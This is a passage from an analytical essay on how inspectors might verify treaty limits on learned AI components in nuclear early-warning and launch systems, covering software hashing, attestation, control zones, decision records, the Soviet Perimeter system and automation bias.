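Wheeler's answer is independent double compilation. Inspectors compile the source code of the host's compiler with an unrelated compiler of their own. This produces a working compiler whose binary won't match the host's, since two compilers rarely translate anything identically. But because it follows the same source code, it should translate any program exactly as the host's compiler would. The inspectors then use it to compile that source code again. If the host's compiler contains no hidden code and its makers compiled it with itself, the second result should match it bit for bit. Hidden code would make the two differ, unless the inspectors' own compiler contained the same hidden code.

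Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler with deliberately hidden code, which the comparison exposed. He points out that the defender has an unusual advantage, because an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) recommends another defence, bootstrappable builds, in which engineers build a compiler in stages, starting from a program small enough for people to check.

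Double compilation shows that an executable corresponds to its source code, so what inspectors learn from reading the source code applies to the program that runs. The source code may still contain something malicious. To rely on the result, inspectors have to trust the computer they compile on, which can be their own.

Inspectors also have to trust the host's processors, and according to Wheeler, comparing chips is much harder than comparing files. Inspectors would need tools such as electron microscopes to judge whether two chips are the same. Genuine chips have small defects, so they might fail the comparison. Manufacturers also adjust layouts in ways they don't disclose even to the chips' designers. Even if one chip passes, the next one off the production line might not.

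### After the inspectors leave

Mittelsteadt notes that a host could change its software immediately after an inspection. A treaty could try to prevent such changes, record them, or make them risky.

In remote attestation, a computer reports what it is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general design for internet engineers. When the computer starts, a program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system, which can then hash the launch detector. The computer signs these hashes with a secret key and sends them to the inspectors, who compare them with the hashes on record. The inspectors can send a fresh random number to be included in the report, so that the host can't replay an old one.

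Each program in this chain checks the next one, but inspectors have to trust the first program, which nothing checks, and the chip that holds the key, usually on the manufacturer's word alone. In a treaty between nuclear powers, the manufacturer might well be a company under the host's jurisdiction.

The host would also possess the machine, and commercial attestation isn't designed to withstand physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device inserted between processor and memory could expose data the processor was supposed to protect. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside the product's scope and that the company plans no countermeasure. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. A host that extracted the key used to sign attestation reports could forge them.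 Even a genuine report shows only that some computer is running the approved software, and that computer could be connected to nothing while another one processes the satellite data.

Tamper-evident seals are simpler. A seal might be a loop of optical fibre around a cabinet door, with a pattern of light that changes if anyone cuts and rejoins the fibre. It shows inspectors that someone has opened the cabinet, but can't stop them from doing so. It doesn't show changes made over a network cable, so the software inside would have to be in memory that nobody can rewrite electronically. Inspectors would also have to trust that the cabinet has no other opening and that the processor has no second memory to load from. Technicians would have to break the seal to replace a failed part, and if this happened often, a broken seal would be weak evidence of cheating.

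Mittelsteadt suggests monitoring a computer's radio emissions, which vary with the instructions it is carrying out. A sensor would learn the normal patterns and report any unfamiliar one. He cites American military-funded research in which this technique detected malicious code more than 99 per cent of the time. That research was about intruders' code, though, and a host replacing its own software could also tamper with the sensor or the shielding around it. Ageing circuits and nearby equipment such as radar jammers might also change the emissions and cause false reports. Mittelsteadt considers the method minimally invasive, but he also writes that intercepted emissions can reveal the code itself, which would give a host good reason to refuse.

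### The odds of catching a swap

Inspectors can also come back unannounced and hash the software again. Suppose a state has 20 declared sites, inspectors visit five of them each year, chosen at random, and the host has swapped the software at one. They miss the swap if all five sites they choose are clean:

```
19/20 × 18/19 × 17/18 × 16/17 × 15/16 = 15/20 = 75%
```

So they have a 25 per cent chance of catching it. In general, with one swapped site among n and k visits, the chance is k/n. It rises quickly if the host swaps more sites:

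| Swapped sites out of 20 | Chance that five visits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |

If a single site stays swapped and the inspectors draw a new sample every year, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding it within four years and 94 per cent within ten. Mittelsteadt quotes the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. Ten years would be too slow for most such violations.

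In a warning system, unlike in this example, a host that wants a forbidden attack-assessment program needs it only at the centre that assesses attacks, so inspectors should visit that centre every time and sample only the less important sites. The calculation also assumes that a visit always reveals a swap. For that to be true, inspectors would need the same trustworthy means of reading the storage as on their first visit, and they would have to arrive before the staff could put the approved version back.

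### When the software is supposed to change

A hash shows that software has changed, but not whether the change matters. Either correcting a spelling mistake on a display or deleting the radar condition would produce an entirely new hash.

A learned component that keeps training in service changes its parameters, so a recorded hash soon stops matching. Inspectors could record the training program and the starting parameters, but to calculate what the parameters should be now, they would have to replay all the sensor data received since. The host would have to store that data and let foreign inspectors use it. Attestation could mislead them because its basic measurement, as Wilde and colleagues explain, is a hash of a program's initial code and data, which would keep matching while the detector's behaviour changed. Freezing the model removes the problem. Rule-based filters that re-estimate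 their own noise constants cause a milder version of it, but they have few constants, and a treaty could set a permitted range for each.

Frequent updates make both kinds of software harder to verify. If the host updates its detector every month and inspectors come once a year, they see only one of every twelve versions in use. A treaty could require the host to register the hash of each version before installing it and to keep a copy that inspectors may ask to examine later. A host that wanted to cheat would then have to either register the forbidden version, which leaves lasting evidence, or run it unregistered and risk discovery during a surprise visit. The registered hashes would have to cover data files as well as programs, since a new set of missile profiles can change what a detector reports as much as new code can.

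Updates to rule-based software are easier to inspect than updates to learned software. A simple tool can list the lines of code that changed, and inspectors can concentrate on those and rerun any earlier proof. Retraining a network typically changes almost every parameter slightly, so the list of changes is as long as the model and nobody can read it, and inspectors would have to repeat all their tests. A state that retrained its detector once every five years might still give inspectors less work than one that rewrote its rules every month.

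Some software changes are too urgent to wait for inspection. After the false alerts of June 1980, NORAD rewrote the way it checked its warning messages, and a treaty requiring permission first would have left a known source of false alarms in service until approval came. Any workable agreement would have to let a state install an emergency patch at once, provided it registered the hash within hours and accepted an examination afterwards. A cheating state could use the same exception to install a forbidden version at the start of a crisis, when it would be most valuable. Limiting the number of emergency patches per year would make repeated cheating harder but would not prevent the single violation a cheating state would need.

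### A second system

Even if inspectors confirm that the declared warning centre runs the declared detector and nothing else, the host could still have another centre. States have an ordinary reason to build duplicates, because an enemy would probably attack the main centre first. Satellites send their readings down by radio, and a second ground station in the right place, with the right decryption keys, can receive the same signal without leaving any trace at the first. A treaty could require a complete list of warning centres, but inspectors at the listed ones would learn little about any the host had left out.

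Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recounts that inspections for secret nuclear weapons programs originally concentrated on the facilities that states declared. They repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to developing a weapon despite being inspected. Governments then strengthened the agreements, and international inspectors now investigate suspect sites much more often, relying partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, although that record would not include undetected failures.

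The comparison makes software inspection look more effective than it is. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, specialised equipment and a large building, all of which intelligence agencies can look for. A second launch detector is harder to find because it needs only a copy of a file, an ordinary computer and a feed of sensor data.

Missile-defence crews, space trackers and intelligence analysts can have legitimate uses for early-warning data. Any of them could run a learned classifier in their existing buildings, in parallel with the official detector, and telephone the warning centre with the result. Inspectors could list and hash every program on the warning computers without finding this classifier. A treaty could forbid such a program from contributing to attack warnings, but no state is likely to let foreigners search its intelligence agencies to check compliance.

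A wartime mode could be built into the inspected program and triggered by a switch or a coded message, or it could be a separate version that staff load only when a crisis begins. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a built-in mode in fixed code, because a proof that covers every input also covers the trigger, but they have a much poorer chance in a large neural network. With a separate version, every peacetime hash would match, because the approved version would be running during each visit. Armed forces commonly keep some radar settings unused until wartime so that an enemy can't prepare for them, and a state might defend a reserve version of its warning software on the same grounds.

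Intelligence could fill some of these gaps. Baker lists methods that aren't limited to declared sites, including satellites, human sources, the monitoring of purchases and challenge inspections, in which one state can demand access to a place it suspects. A satellite photograph might show a new antenna or a hardened building. Messages intercepted during an exercise or a missile test might show officers reacting to a launch before the declared software could have reported it. But a government may be unwilling to present such evidence, because that could reveal how it was collected. Staff at a suspected site could also erase a program while the two sides argued about access. If the wartime version is on a disk in a safe, the best source is probably someone who has worked on it and is willing to talk.

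## Confirming that a learned component cannot reach the launch decision

Alice Saltini, in an article for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, proposes that the nine nuclear-armed states stop integrating neural networks into critical NC3 systems. She illustrates the danger with a hypothetical crisis in 2029, in which the United States is fighting China over Taiwan and relies on a deep-learning warning system with a perfect record of detecting test launches. The system falsely reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles, an operator assesses the report with no time for further checks, and the United States decides to counterattack.

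The moratorium would last until states had agreed on robust criteria for using neural networks in NC3, or until the networks became substantially more reliable and easier to interpret. Saltini leaves verification methods to talks during the pause. Her precedent is the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, which helped bring about US support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Other countries could monitor that moratorium from their own territory because seismometers can detect underground nuclear explosions. A neural network in a warning centre produces no such signal, so inspectors would have to establish what software runs in every critical system, and the proposal doesn't list those systems.

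### Presence, control and human decision

In Saltini's story an operator assessed the warning and people decided to strike, so the United States arguably kept its promise of a human in the loop. Her moratorium would have kept the network out of the warning system altogether. A treaty could impose any of three obligations, each of which needs different evidence:

- Under a presence ban, a listed system contains no learned component at all.
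- Under a control ban, a system may contain learned components, but none of them can trigger a named function, such as sending a launch order.
- Under a human-decision duty, a person makes a named decision, whatever software is involved.

| Arrangement | Presence ban | Control ban | Human-decision duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule fires the missiles when sensors report an attack | Met | Met | Breached |
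| A learned detector warns a leader, who decides | Breached | Met | Met |
| A learned program could send the launch order, but staff keep it switched off and a leader decides | Breached | Breached | Met |

Some people who shaped American policy would reject a ban on any AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear weapons and AI at the State Department and the White House, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and wants to restrict only its role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He insists that a human make that decision only for the first use. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects leaders to delegate decisions, possibly some of them to AI.

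In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, says that some decades from now a president might approve one attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and strike the targets themselves. Anyone drafting a rule that requires a human decision would have to say whether one approval is enough to cover the many decisions the machines would then make.

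### Open zones and closed zones

Mittelsteadt's inspection scheme suits a control ban, but he designed it for machines such as military drones, so applying it to NC3 is an extension. A drone has many subsystems with their own software, and most of them have nothing to do with firing its weapons. The state opens the subsystems that carry out the restricted function to inspectors, as "verification zones". It can keep the others closed as "quarantine zones", but inspectors then assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.

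Inspectors trace each instruction that enters a verification zone back to its source. If an instruction could have come from a quarantine zone, they have to assume that AI could control the function. If every instruction comes from a person, or from open software without AI, the system complies with the control ban. For a drone, inspectors would open the weapons-release subsystem but could ignore fuel management.

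Engineers can separate the zones with an air gap, leaving no physical connection between them. They can also install a checkpoint, a program that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint could be short enough for inspectors to read in full, and perhaps for engineers to prove correct. In Mittelsteadt's example, a checkpoint lets a closed navigation program pass on coordinates but blocks any instruction to fire.

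He admits that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way. Sending every instruction through one point could slow a system down, and showing its workings to foreigners could make it easier to attack. He expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they build new systems, and compares the effort to the destruction of chemical weapons. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

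Mittelsteadt's treatment of operating systems is a bigger problem. He thinks states will refuse to let inspectors examine them, and suggests that inspectors accept them as black boxes. But a closed operating system could alter an open program as it loads, or insert an instruction after the checkpoint. By the scheme's test, inspectors would have to assume that AI could control any program running on such a system. A verification zone in NC3 would therefore need a separate computer with an operating system that inspectors can examine. A small kernel such as seL4 would be a good candidate because its proofs cover interference between programs.

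### From the satellite to the silo

A state would almost certainly keep its detection software closed to inspectors, because the software reveals what its satellites can see. It would probably also close the programs that merge radar and satellite tracks and estimate targets. Inspectors would assume that all these programs contain learned components. The programs have to send information to the officers at the warning centre, but not to a missile. Inspectors would therefore look for any cable or radio link from these computers to the launch equipment, and any link they found would need a checkpoint.

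Mittelsteadt's scheme traces instructions, so it doesn't cover the warnings displayed to officers and leaders. A screen showing 200 incoming missiles passes the test because it can't launch anything by itself, but it may be the reason the president orders a launch.

Response options are harder to classify. Suppose decision-support software lists five options, the leader chooses the third, and staff encode that choice. A person gave the instruction, but the targets in that option may have come from a learned planning program in a closed zone. A ban that only stopped learned software from sending the launch order would allow this. A ban that also covered the choice of targets would not, but to check compliance, inspectors would have to trace target data, which no state is likely to show them.

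The communications network could stay closed if launch crews accept only orders with a valid code, because a program without the code can't forge an order, though it could still delay or block a genuine one. Inspectors would have to confirm that no computer in a closed zone stores the codes. The equipment at the end of the chain, which checks the order and fires the missile, is the natural verification zone.

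Inspectors might therefore be able to confirm a control ban from the leader's order onwards, but only for the connections they are shown. They couldn't use the scheme to confirm a presence ban in early warning, because they would assume that the closed software contains AI. If "critical NC3" includes detection, as Saltini's example suggests, inspectors can't use Mittelsteadt's zones to verify Saltini's moratorium.

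A list of nuclear systems would also leave out software outside those systems that influences leaders. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many conventional sensors, networks and intelligence systems feed or could feed into them. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of a crisis. He wants American officials to require disclosure whenever an assessment that supports nuclear options has used generative AI. A government could enforce this on its own analysts, but foreign inspectors would be unlikely to spot an omission.

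### Links and keys

In a few places, inspectors could examine a physical device instead of the software behind it. One such device is a one-way data link, often called a data diode. A transmitter at one end turns data into flashes of light in an optical fibre, and a detector at the other end turns the flashes back into data. The sending end has no detector and the receiving end has no light source, so no data can travel backwards, whatever programs run on the two computers. Inspectors can open both units to check this, or the two states can build the units together.

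Launch equipment has to report whether each missile is ready and whether anything has failed. If these reports leave through a one-way link, planning and warning computers can receive them but can't send a command back along the same fibre. The direction is essential because a one-way link from the warning centre to the launch equipment could carry commands.

With a one-way link, the receiver can't report a damaged message, so the sender has to repeat every message. New software and target data can't come in through an outward link, so technicians have to carry them in on a disk, and inspectors would have to treat the disk as a possible route for a learned component. The equipment also needs some way to receive a launch order. American crews can launch Minuteman missiles by radio from an aircraft if the underground control centres are destroyed. Inspectors at a silo could find the radio receiver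 and confirm that it requires a code, but they couldn't tell from there which people or computers hold it.

Launch keys can give even stronger evidence, depending on the wiring. In the better design, the key operates a switch in the circuit that carries the firing current. No current can flow while the switch is open, which an inspector can confirm by following the wires and using a meter. In the weaker design, a computer reads the position of the key, and a program fires the missile if the key is turned. Someone could rewrite that program to ignore the reading. The two designs look the same from the crew's seats, so inspectors would have to see behind the panel. They should also look for a relay that bypasses the switch and a motor that could turn it. Seals on the panel would then give some protection against later changes.

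### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could also examine the processors instead of the software. Mittelsteadt proposes checking whether a subsystem contains chips designed for AI, which do many simple calculations in parallel at low precision and have fast access to memory. If the subsystem has no such chip and no connection to a computer that has one, he considers it likely to be free of AI control. He would use the method as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly.

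Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that an AI chip in a captured drone doesn't prove that the drone was autonomous, but that its absence would be "strong evidence" that it wasn't. This is reasonable for a small aircraft that has to process video on battery power. A warning centre has mains electricity and room for racks of ordinary computers, which could run a learned component, so the absence of AI chips there would be weaker evidence.

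The networks that matter for early warning can also be small. The sixteen-parameter detector needs twelve multiplications for each reading, which any processor made in the last forty years can do in time. A network from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system needs about 13,000 multiplications, and a laptop can do billions a second. An ordinary server processor can run even the image classifier with 138 million parameters in a fraction of a second, although the classifier uses many of them repeatedly and needs about 15 billion multiplications per image. The older American warning satellites scanned the same area about once every ten seconds, so a detector built on such a classifier could keep up without an AI chip, at least if it examined only small patches around bright points.

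The method works better for large language models that might advise a leader. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In the conventional design, the computer reads every parameter from memory for roughly each word it produces. A server processor that reads 300 gigabytes a second would therefore produce about two words a second, which is inconveniently slow in a ten-minute crisis. But much smaller models run well on laptops. Many laptop processors also now include circuits for neural networks, so an inspector might find "AI chips" in computers that have never run a model.

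A treaty limit on the memory of the launch equipment would not reliably exclude a learned component, because some are very small. An ACAS Xu network takes up about 26 kilobytes, less than the memory of a home computer from 1982.

### Recording who decided

Inspecting wires and chips can't establish that a person made a decision. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose using records to check each attack afterwards, because they consider it "virtually impossible" to verify beforehand that the software has no autonomous option. They were writing about remotely controlled armed vehicles, where a software change could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited autonomous one.

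The operator's console would record the images and data the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and each command. It would also record identity codes for the operator and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys that each of them must guard, and the weapon wouldn't work without the keys. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to everyone, would store a hash of the record and the time of the command.

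A second glass box on the weapon records the time of firing and receives the console's hash over the communications link. The time recorded at the console has to be earlier than the time recorded at the weapon, or the command can't have caused the shot. Inspectors collect the hashes on periodic visits. If they later suspect that a weapon acted on its own, they ask for the full record and check it against the hash, which would expose any editing.

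Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that inspectors could choose attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted faster than a person could. They would get the data months later, when it could no longer help an enemy. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which published the 2013 proposal, claims that the prospect of such inquiries should be enough to deter the use of autonomous weapons. Altmann is more cautious and says that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat. A state could stage a video of an operator pressing a button while a program makes the real choice. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

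Deterrence through later inquiry works poorly for nuclear weapons, because inspectors are unlikely to be able to examine the records after a nuclear war. Gubrud and Altmann say that matters of strategic concern may need stronger measures. The scheme would be more useful for events short of war, such as exercises, test launches and false alarms. For example, each of NORAD's threat conferences in 1979 and 1980 could have produced a record of what the officers saw, what they concluded and how long they took. But unlike a drone attack, which leaves wreckage and witnesses, a warning conference leaves no trace outside the building, so if the host recorded nothing, inspectors might never know that the conference had taken place.

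Gubrud and Altmann also want commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". No leader could meet this standard when launching on warning, because software, whether rule-based or learned, has already processed all the evidence.

### A leader with one source of information

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines AI processing the sensor data, assessing the attack and giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader makes the decision, but has only the information the AI provides. This arrangement would satisfy most promises of human control and still alarm nearly everyone.

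This chain breaches a presence ban but can comply fully with a control ban, since a one-way link and a keyed switch could isolate the AI from the missiles. The records would also be in order. Every hash would match, and the records would show the leader reading the screen, speaking to the crew and giving the right code before the first missile left its silo.

The record of what the leader's screen displayed would be the most useful part. If the screen showed only a recommendation and a confidence figure, investigators could conclude that the leader had no independent evidence to consider. A treaty could therefore specify steps that must come before a decision, such as a call with an officer at a radar station, and inspectors could check the records of exercises for them. Calls like this exposed the false alarm of November 1979. Inspectors could confirm from the records that the leader had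 received a second opinion, but not that it had made any difference.

### Perimeter

The human role in Perimeter, a Soviet launch system also called the Dead Hand, is still disputed. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack had killed the Soviet leaders. Blair (1993), in the New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically. The article also revealed that two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984 had been a test of the system. According to Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, the first came from Kapustin Yar and the second, an intercontinental missile, from a silo in Kazakhstan. The first was a command rocket, which broadcasts launch codes to other missiles as it flies.

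*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, reports a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces who had been responsible for their control systems. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button", and that staff would switch the system on only in a crisis.

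Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and related systems for more than 30 years, gave a different account. In Hines's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov* (1993), he says that he and his subordinates designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials approved it. But he says that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who seems to have been chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that it "was never realized". Korobushin, the other main witness, had described the trigger as operational. The summaries of both interviews are based on the interviewers' notes.

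According to a third account, on the American political blog Daily Kos (2009, a weak source), three or four duty officers sat with a checklist in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow. Before they could launch the command rockets, they had to confirm that the leaders had switched the system on, that communication with the leaders had stopped, and that seismic and other sensors showed nuclear strikes. Soviet planners had considered doing without the officers but decided it was too risky.

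The accounts of Surikov and Daily Kos are consistent if engineers built the command rockets but not the automatic trigger. TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* also describes Perimeter as very similar to an American system of command rockets that needed an active human decision, but notes that few details are public. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. That description doesn't exclude a crew in a bunker. A crewed system seems more likely, but Korobushin was in a position to know. The system may also have changed since, as *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* relays a Russian news agency's report that Perimeter "has been modernized".

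As far as anyone knows, the original Perimeter had no learned components, so on every account it would have complied with a presence ban and a control ban. Whether it would have complied with a human-decision duty depends on the account. If Korobushin was right, the last human act was to switch the system on, perhaps days before the launch. In the bunker version, officers act at the end, but they may have had little to decide once all three conditions were met. A video of an officer launching the rockets would look the same whether he had weighed the evidence or only confirmed that the last condition was met.

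Inspectors inside the bunker could settle part of this dispute fairly quickly by tracing the wiring from the sensors to see whether a signal could fire the command rockets without passing through a switch that a person has to close. Their finding would apply only to that bunker on that day, and the wiring would not show what the officers had orders to do.

### How often people follow the machine

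Lin and Shanahan both warn of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's output. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when information is ambiguous and people have little time. Researchers have measured it in other settings, mostly aviation and medicine.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time. A later study by the same group found that pairs made these errors as often as people working alone, which is discouraging for launch procedures that depend on a second officer.

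Experience helps people resist a wrong suggestion from an AI, but only partly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, all groups were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 45 per cent. An officer who has to judge a smudge on an infrared image faces a similar task, but without the practice radiologists get from seeing real disease every week, because no officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack.

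Mosier, Skitka and others also tested airline pilots in a simulator in 1998. A false message reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed, and nearly all the pilots who saw it shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. An officer who says after an alarm that he checked a second source may therefore be mistaken even if he is sincere, so a recording of his screen would be better evidence than his account.

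None of the participants believed they might start a nuclear war, and people who do believe this may be more sceptical. Warning officers rejected false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983. In the two American cases, they could check with sensors or colleagues, unlike the leader in Lin's example. These cases are also biased towards successes, because a failure could have led to nuclear war.

Records of a single decision can show that a person acted, what was on the screen and how many seconds passed. An approval three seconds after the warning would be good evidence that nobody had thought about it, but an approval after three minutes could involve just as little thought. Records of many decisions could reveal more if officers entered their own verdict on the sensor data before the software displayed its conclusion, and a glass box hashed both. Over several hundred drills and minor alarms, inspectors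 would see how often the officers disagreed with the software and how often they then deferred to it.

The host could also plant errors in the drills. If officers rejected all 30 false detections planted, the 3/n formula would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at which they accept such errors at about one in ten. That bound would apply only to errors of that kind and to officers who probably knew they were in a drill. A president is unlikely to take part in enough drills to establish the same bound.

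## Inspecting without revealing how the warning system works

Inspectors who read detection code, traced cables and studied drill records would learn a good deal about how to defeat a warning system. A state could refuse them for that reason alone, even if it was complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this conflict between verification and security the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that agreements are rare because inspections to check compliance would also reveal other things a state wants to hide. Fear of cheating can't explain the rarity, they argue, because a state could dispel that fear by letting the other side look.

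In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The transparency requirement is that monitoring detects cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that monitoring doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking, or building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements.

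Leaving out a discount for future gains, the transparency requirement is:

```
S × [p + d(1 − p)]  ≥  p × G − k
```

Here p is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors detect it if it doesn't succeed. S is the most the cheater can lose if the agreement ends, G is what it gains by succeeding instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and p is 20 per cent. If G is 30, monitors need at least a 37.5 per cent chance of detection. If G is 50, they need at least 87.5 per cent.

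Warning software fits the model only loosely. In the model, a successful arms programme becomes visible, but forbidden software could run unnoticed for years. Staff can also install it in minutes. Both differences call for closer monitoring. But a forbidden detector wouldn't shift the balance of power the way a hidden missile force would, so G may be small. A state might want one mainly to reduce false alarms, which would benefit its adversary too.

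The historical cases suggest that the security requirement would be harder to meet. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, a risk it could accept only while other countries didn't know about the shortage. A state with a gap in its radar coverage would have the same reason to object. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices responsible for his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Other states would find a refusal to open a warning centre just as hard to interpret.

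Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty found a way around the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

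### Where warning software falls

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) uses two variables to explain which technologies states manage to limit. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies in the study.

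| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe left out components and support functions such as communications, so placing warning software in this table is an inference. The treaty would also have to distinguish learned from rule-based software, rather than military from civilian uses. Judging by the features they examine, inspectors would find this very hard, because both kinds of software are files on ordinary computers in the same rooms, and staff can replace one with the other in minutes.

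Some parts of the chain from satellite to silo are more integrated with other military systems than others. Equipment that checks launch codes does one job, so inspectors would learn little about anything else. Inspecting a reactor likewise reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, which is partly why states accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear technology. Early-warning software is closer to the dead zone, because missile defence and space tracking can use the same data. It may also be getting more integrated. Fujimoto and Benz note that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting command systems across all the armed services includes nuclear command among its five lines of effort.

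Arms control in space is a discouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all of them failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for similar reasons. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because others can observe behaviour from outside, but they concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such limits would therefore be much less useful for software that might contribute to a nuclear launch.

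### What each kind of component gives away

An adversary who saw the four-line launch detector could learn how to evade it. Missile designers would learn from the intensity threshold of 600 how dim an engine has to be to escape notice, and from the duration threshold that they should build one that burns for less than fifty seconds, if they can. Planners would learn from the third condition to jam or destroy the radar first. An adversary could also infer some of the sensor's limits, because engineers tend to set the thresholds just high enough to exclude most clouds and fires. Revealing those limits would do more lasting harm, because a state can change a threshold quickly but can't easily change a satellite in orbit.

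The treaty itself could reveal a weakness in each side's warning system. If it forbade any alarm without radar confirmation, each side would know that it could prevent the other's alarm by blinding the other's radars.

Anyone who has the sixteen parameters of the toy network can work out the same sort of facts with a little arithmetic. For example, when radar confirms a source that lasts 125 seconds, the alarm sounds only if the intensity is above 613. They can also work out that the network can mistake a refinery fire for a launch, and could use this to cause a false alarm.

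An adversary could adapt the method that engineers use to train a large network, calculating how a small change in each pixel, rather than each parameter, would alter the output. Thousands of tiny changes in the right directions can reverse the network's answer. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. An attacker who couldn't edit the satellite's images would have to create such changes by modifying a missile's exhaust or lighting fires, which is much harder. But an attacker who had the parameters could test millions of these modifications on a computer without launching anything. Retraining the network might not help much, because inputs that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task.

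Readability, the main advantage of fixed logic for inspectors, is therefore partly a disadvantage for the host. Inspectors can memorise two thresholds, which no search can prevent, but they can't memorise 138 million parameters. If they may only look at files in a guarded room, a large network is safer to show them than a short rule, but they would learn very little from it. If they could take a copy away, losing the network might do more damage than losing the rule, since an adversary could test any planned attack against it.

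### A red light or a green light

Warhead inspectors face the same problem. A warhead's radiation can confirm that it contains plutonium, but detailed measurements would also reveal secrets of its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this problem with information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show inspectors only an agreed result, such as a red or green light.

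The host needs to know that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspectors need to know that the light depends on the measurement. Princeton University (2019) quotes one of its professors as saying that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

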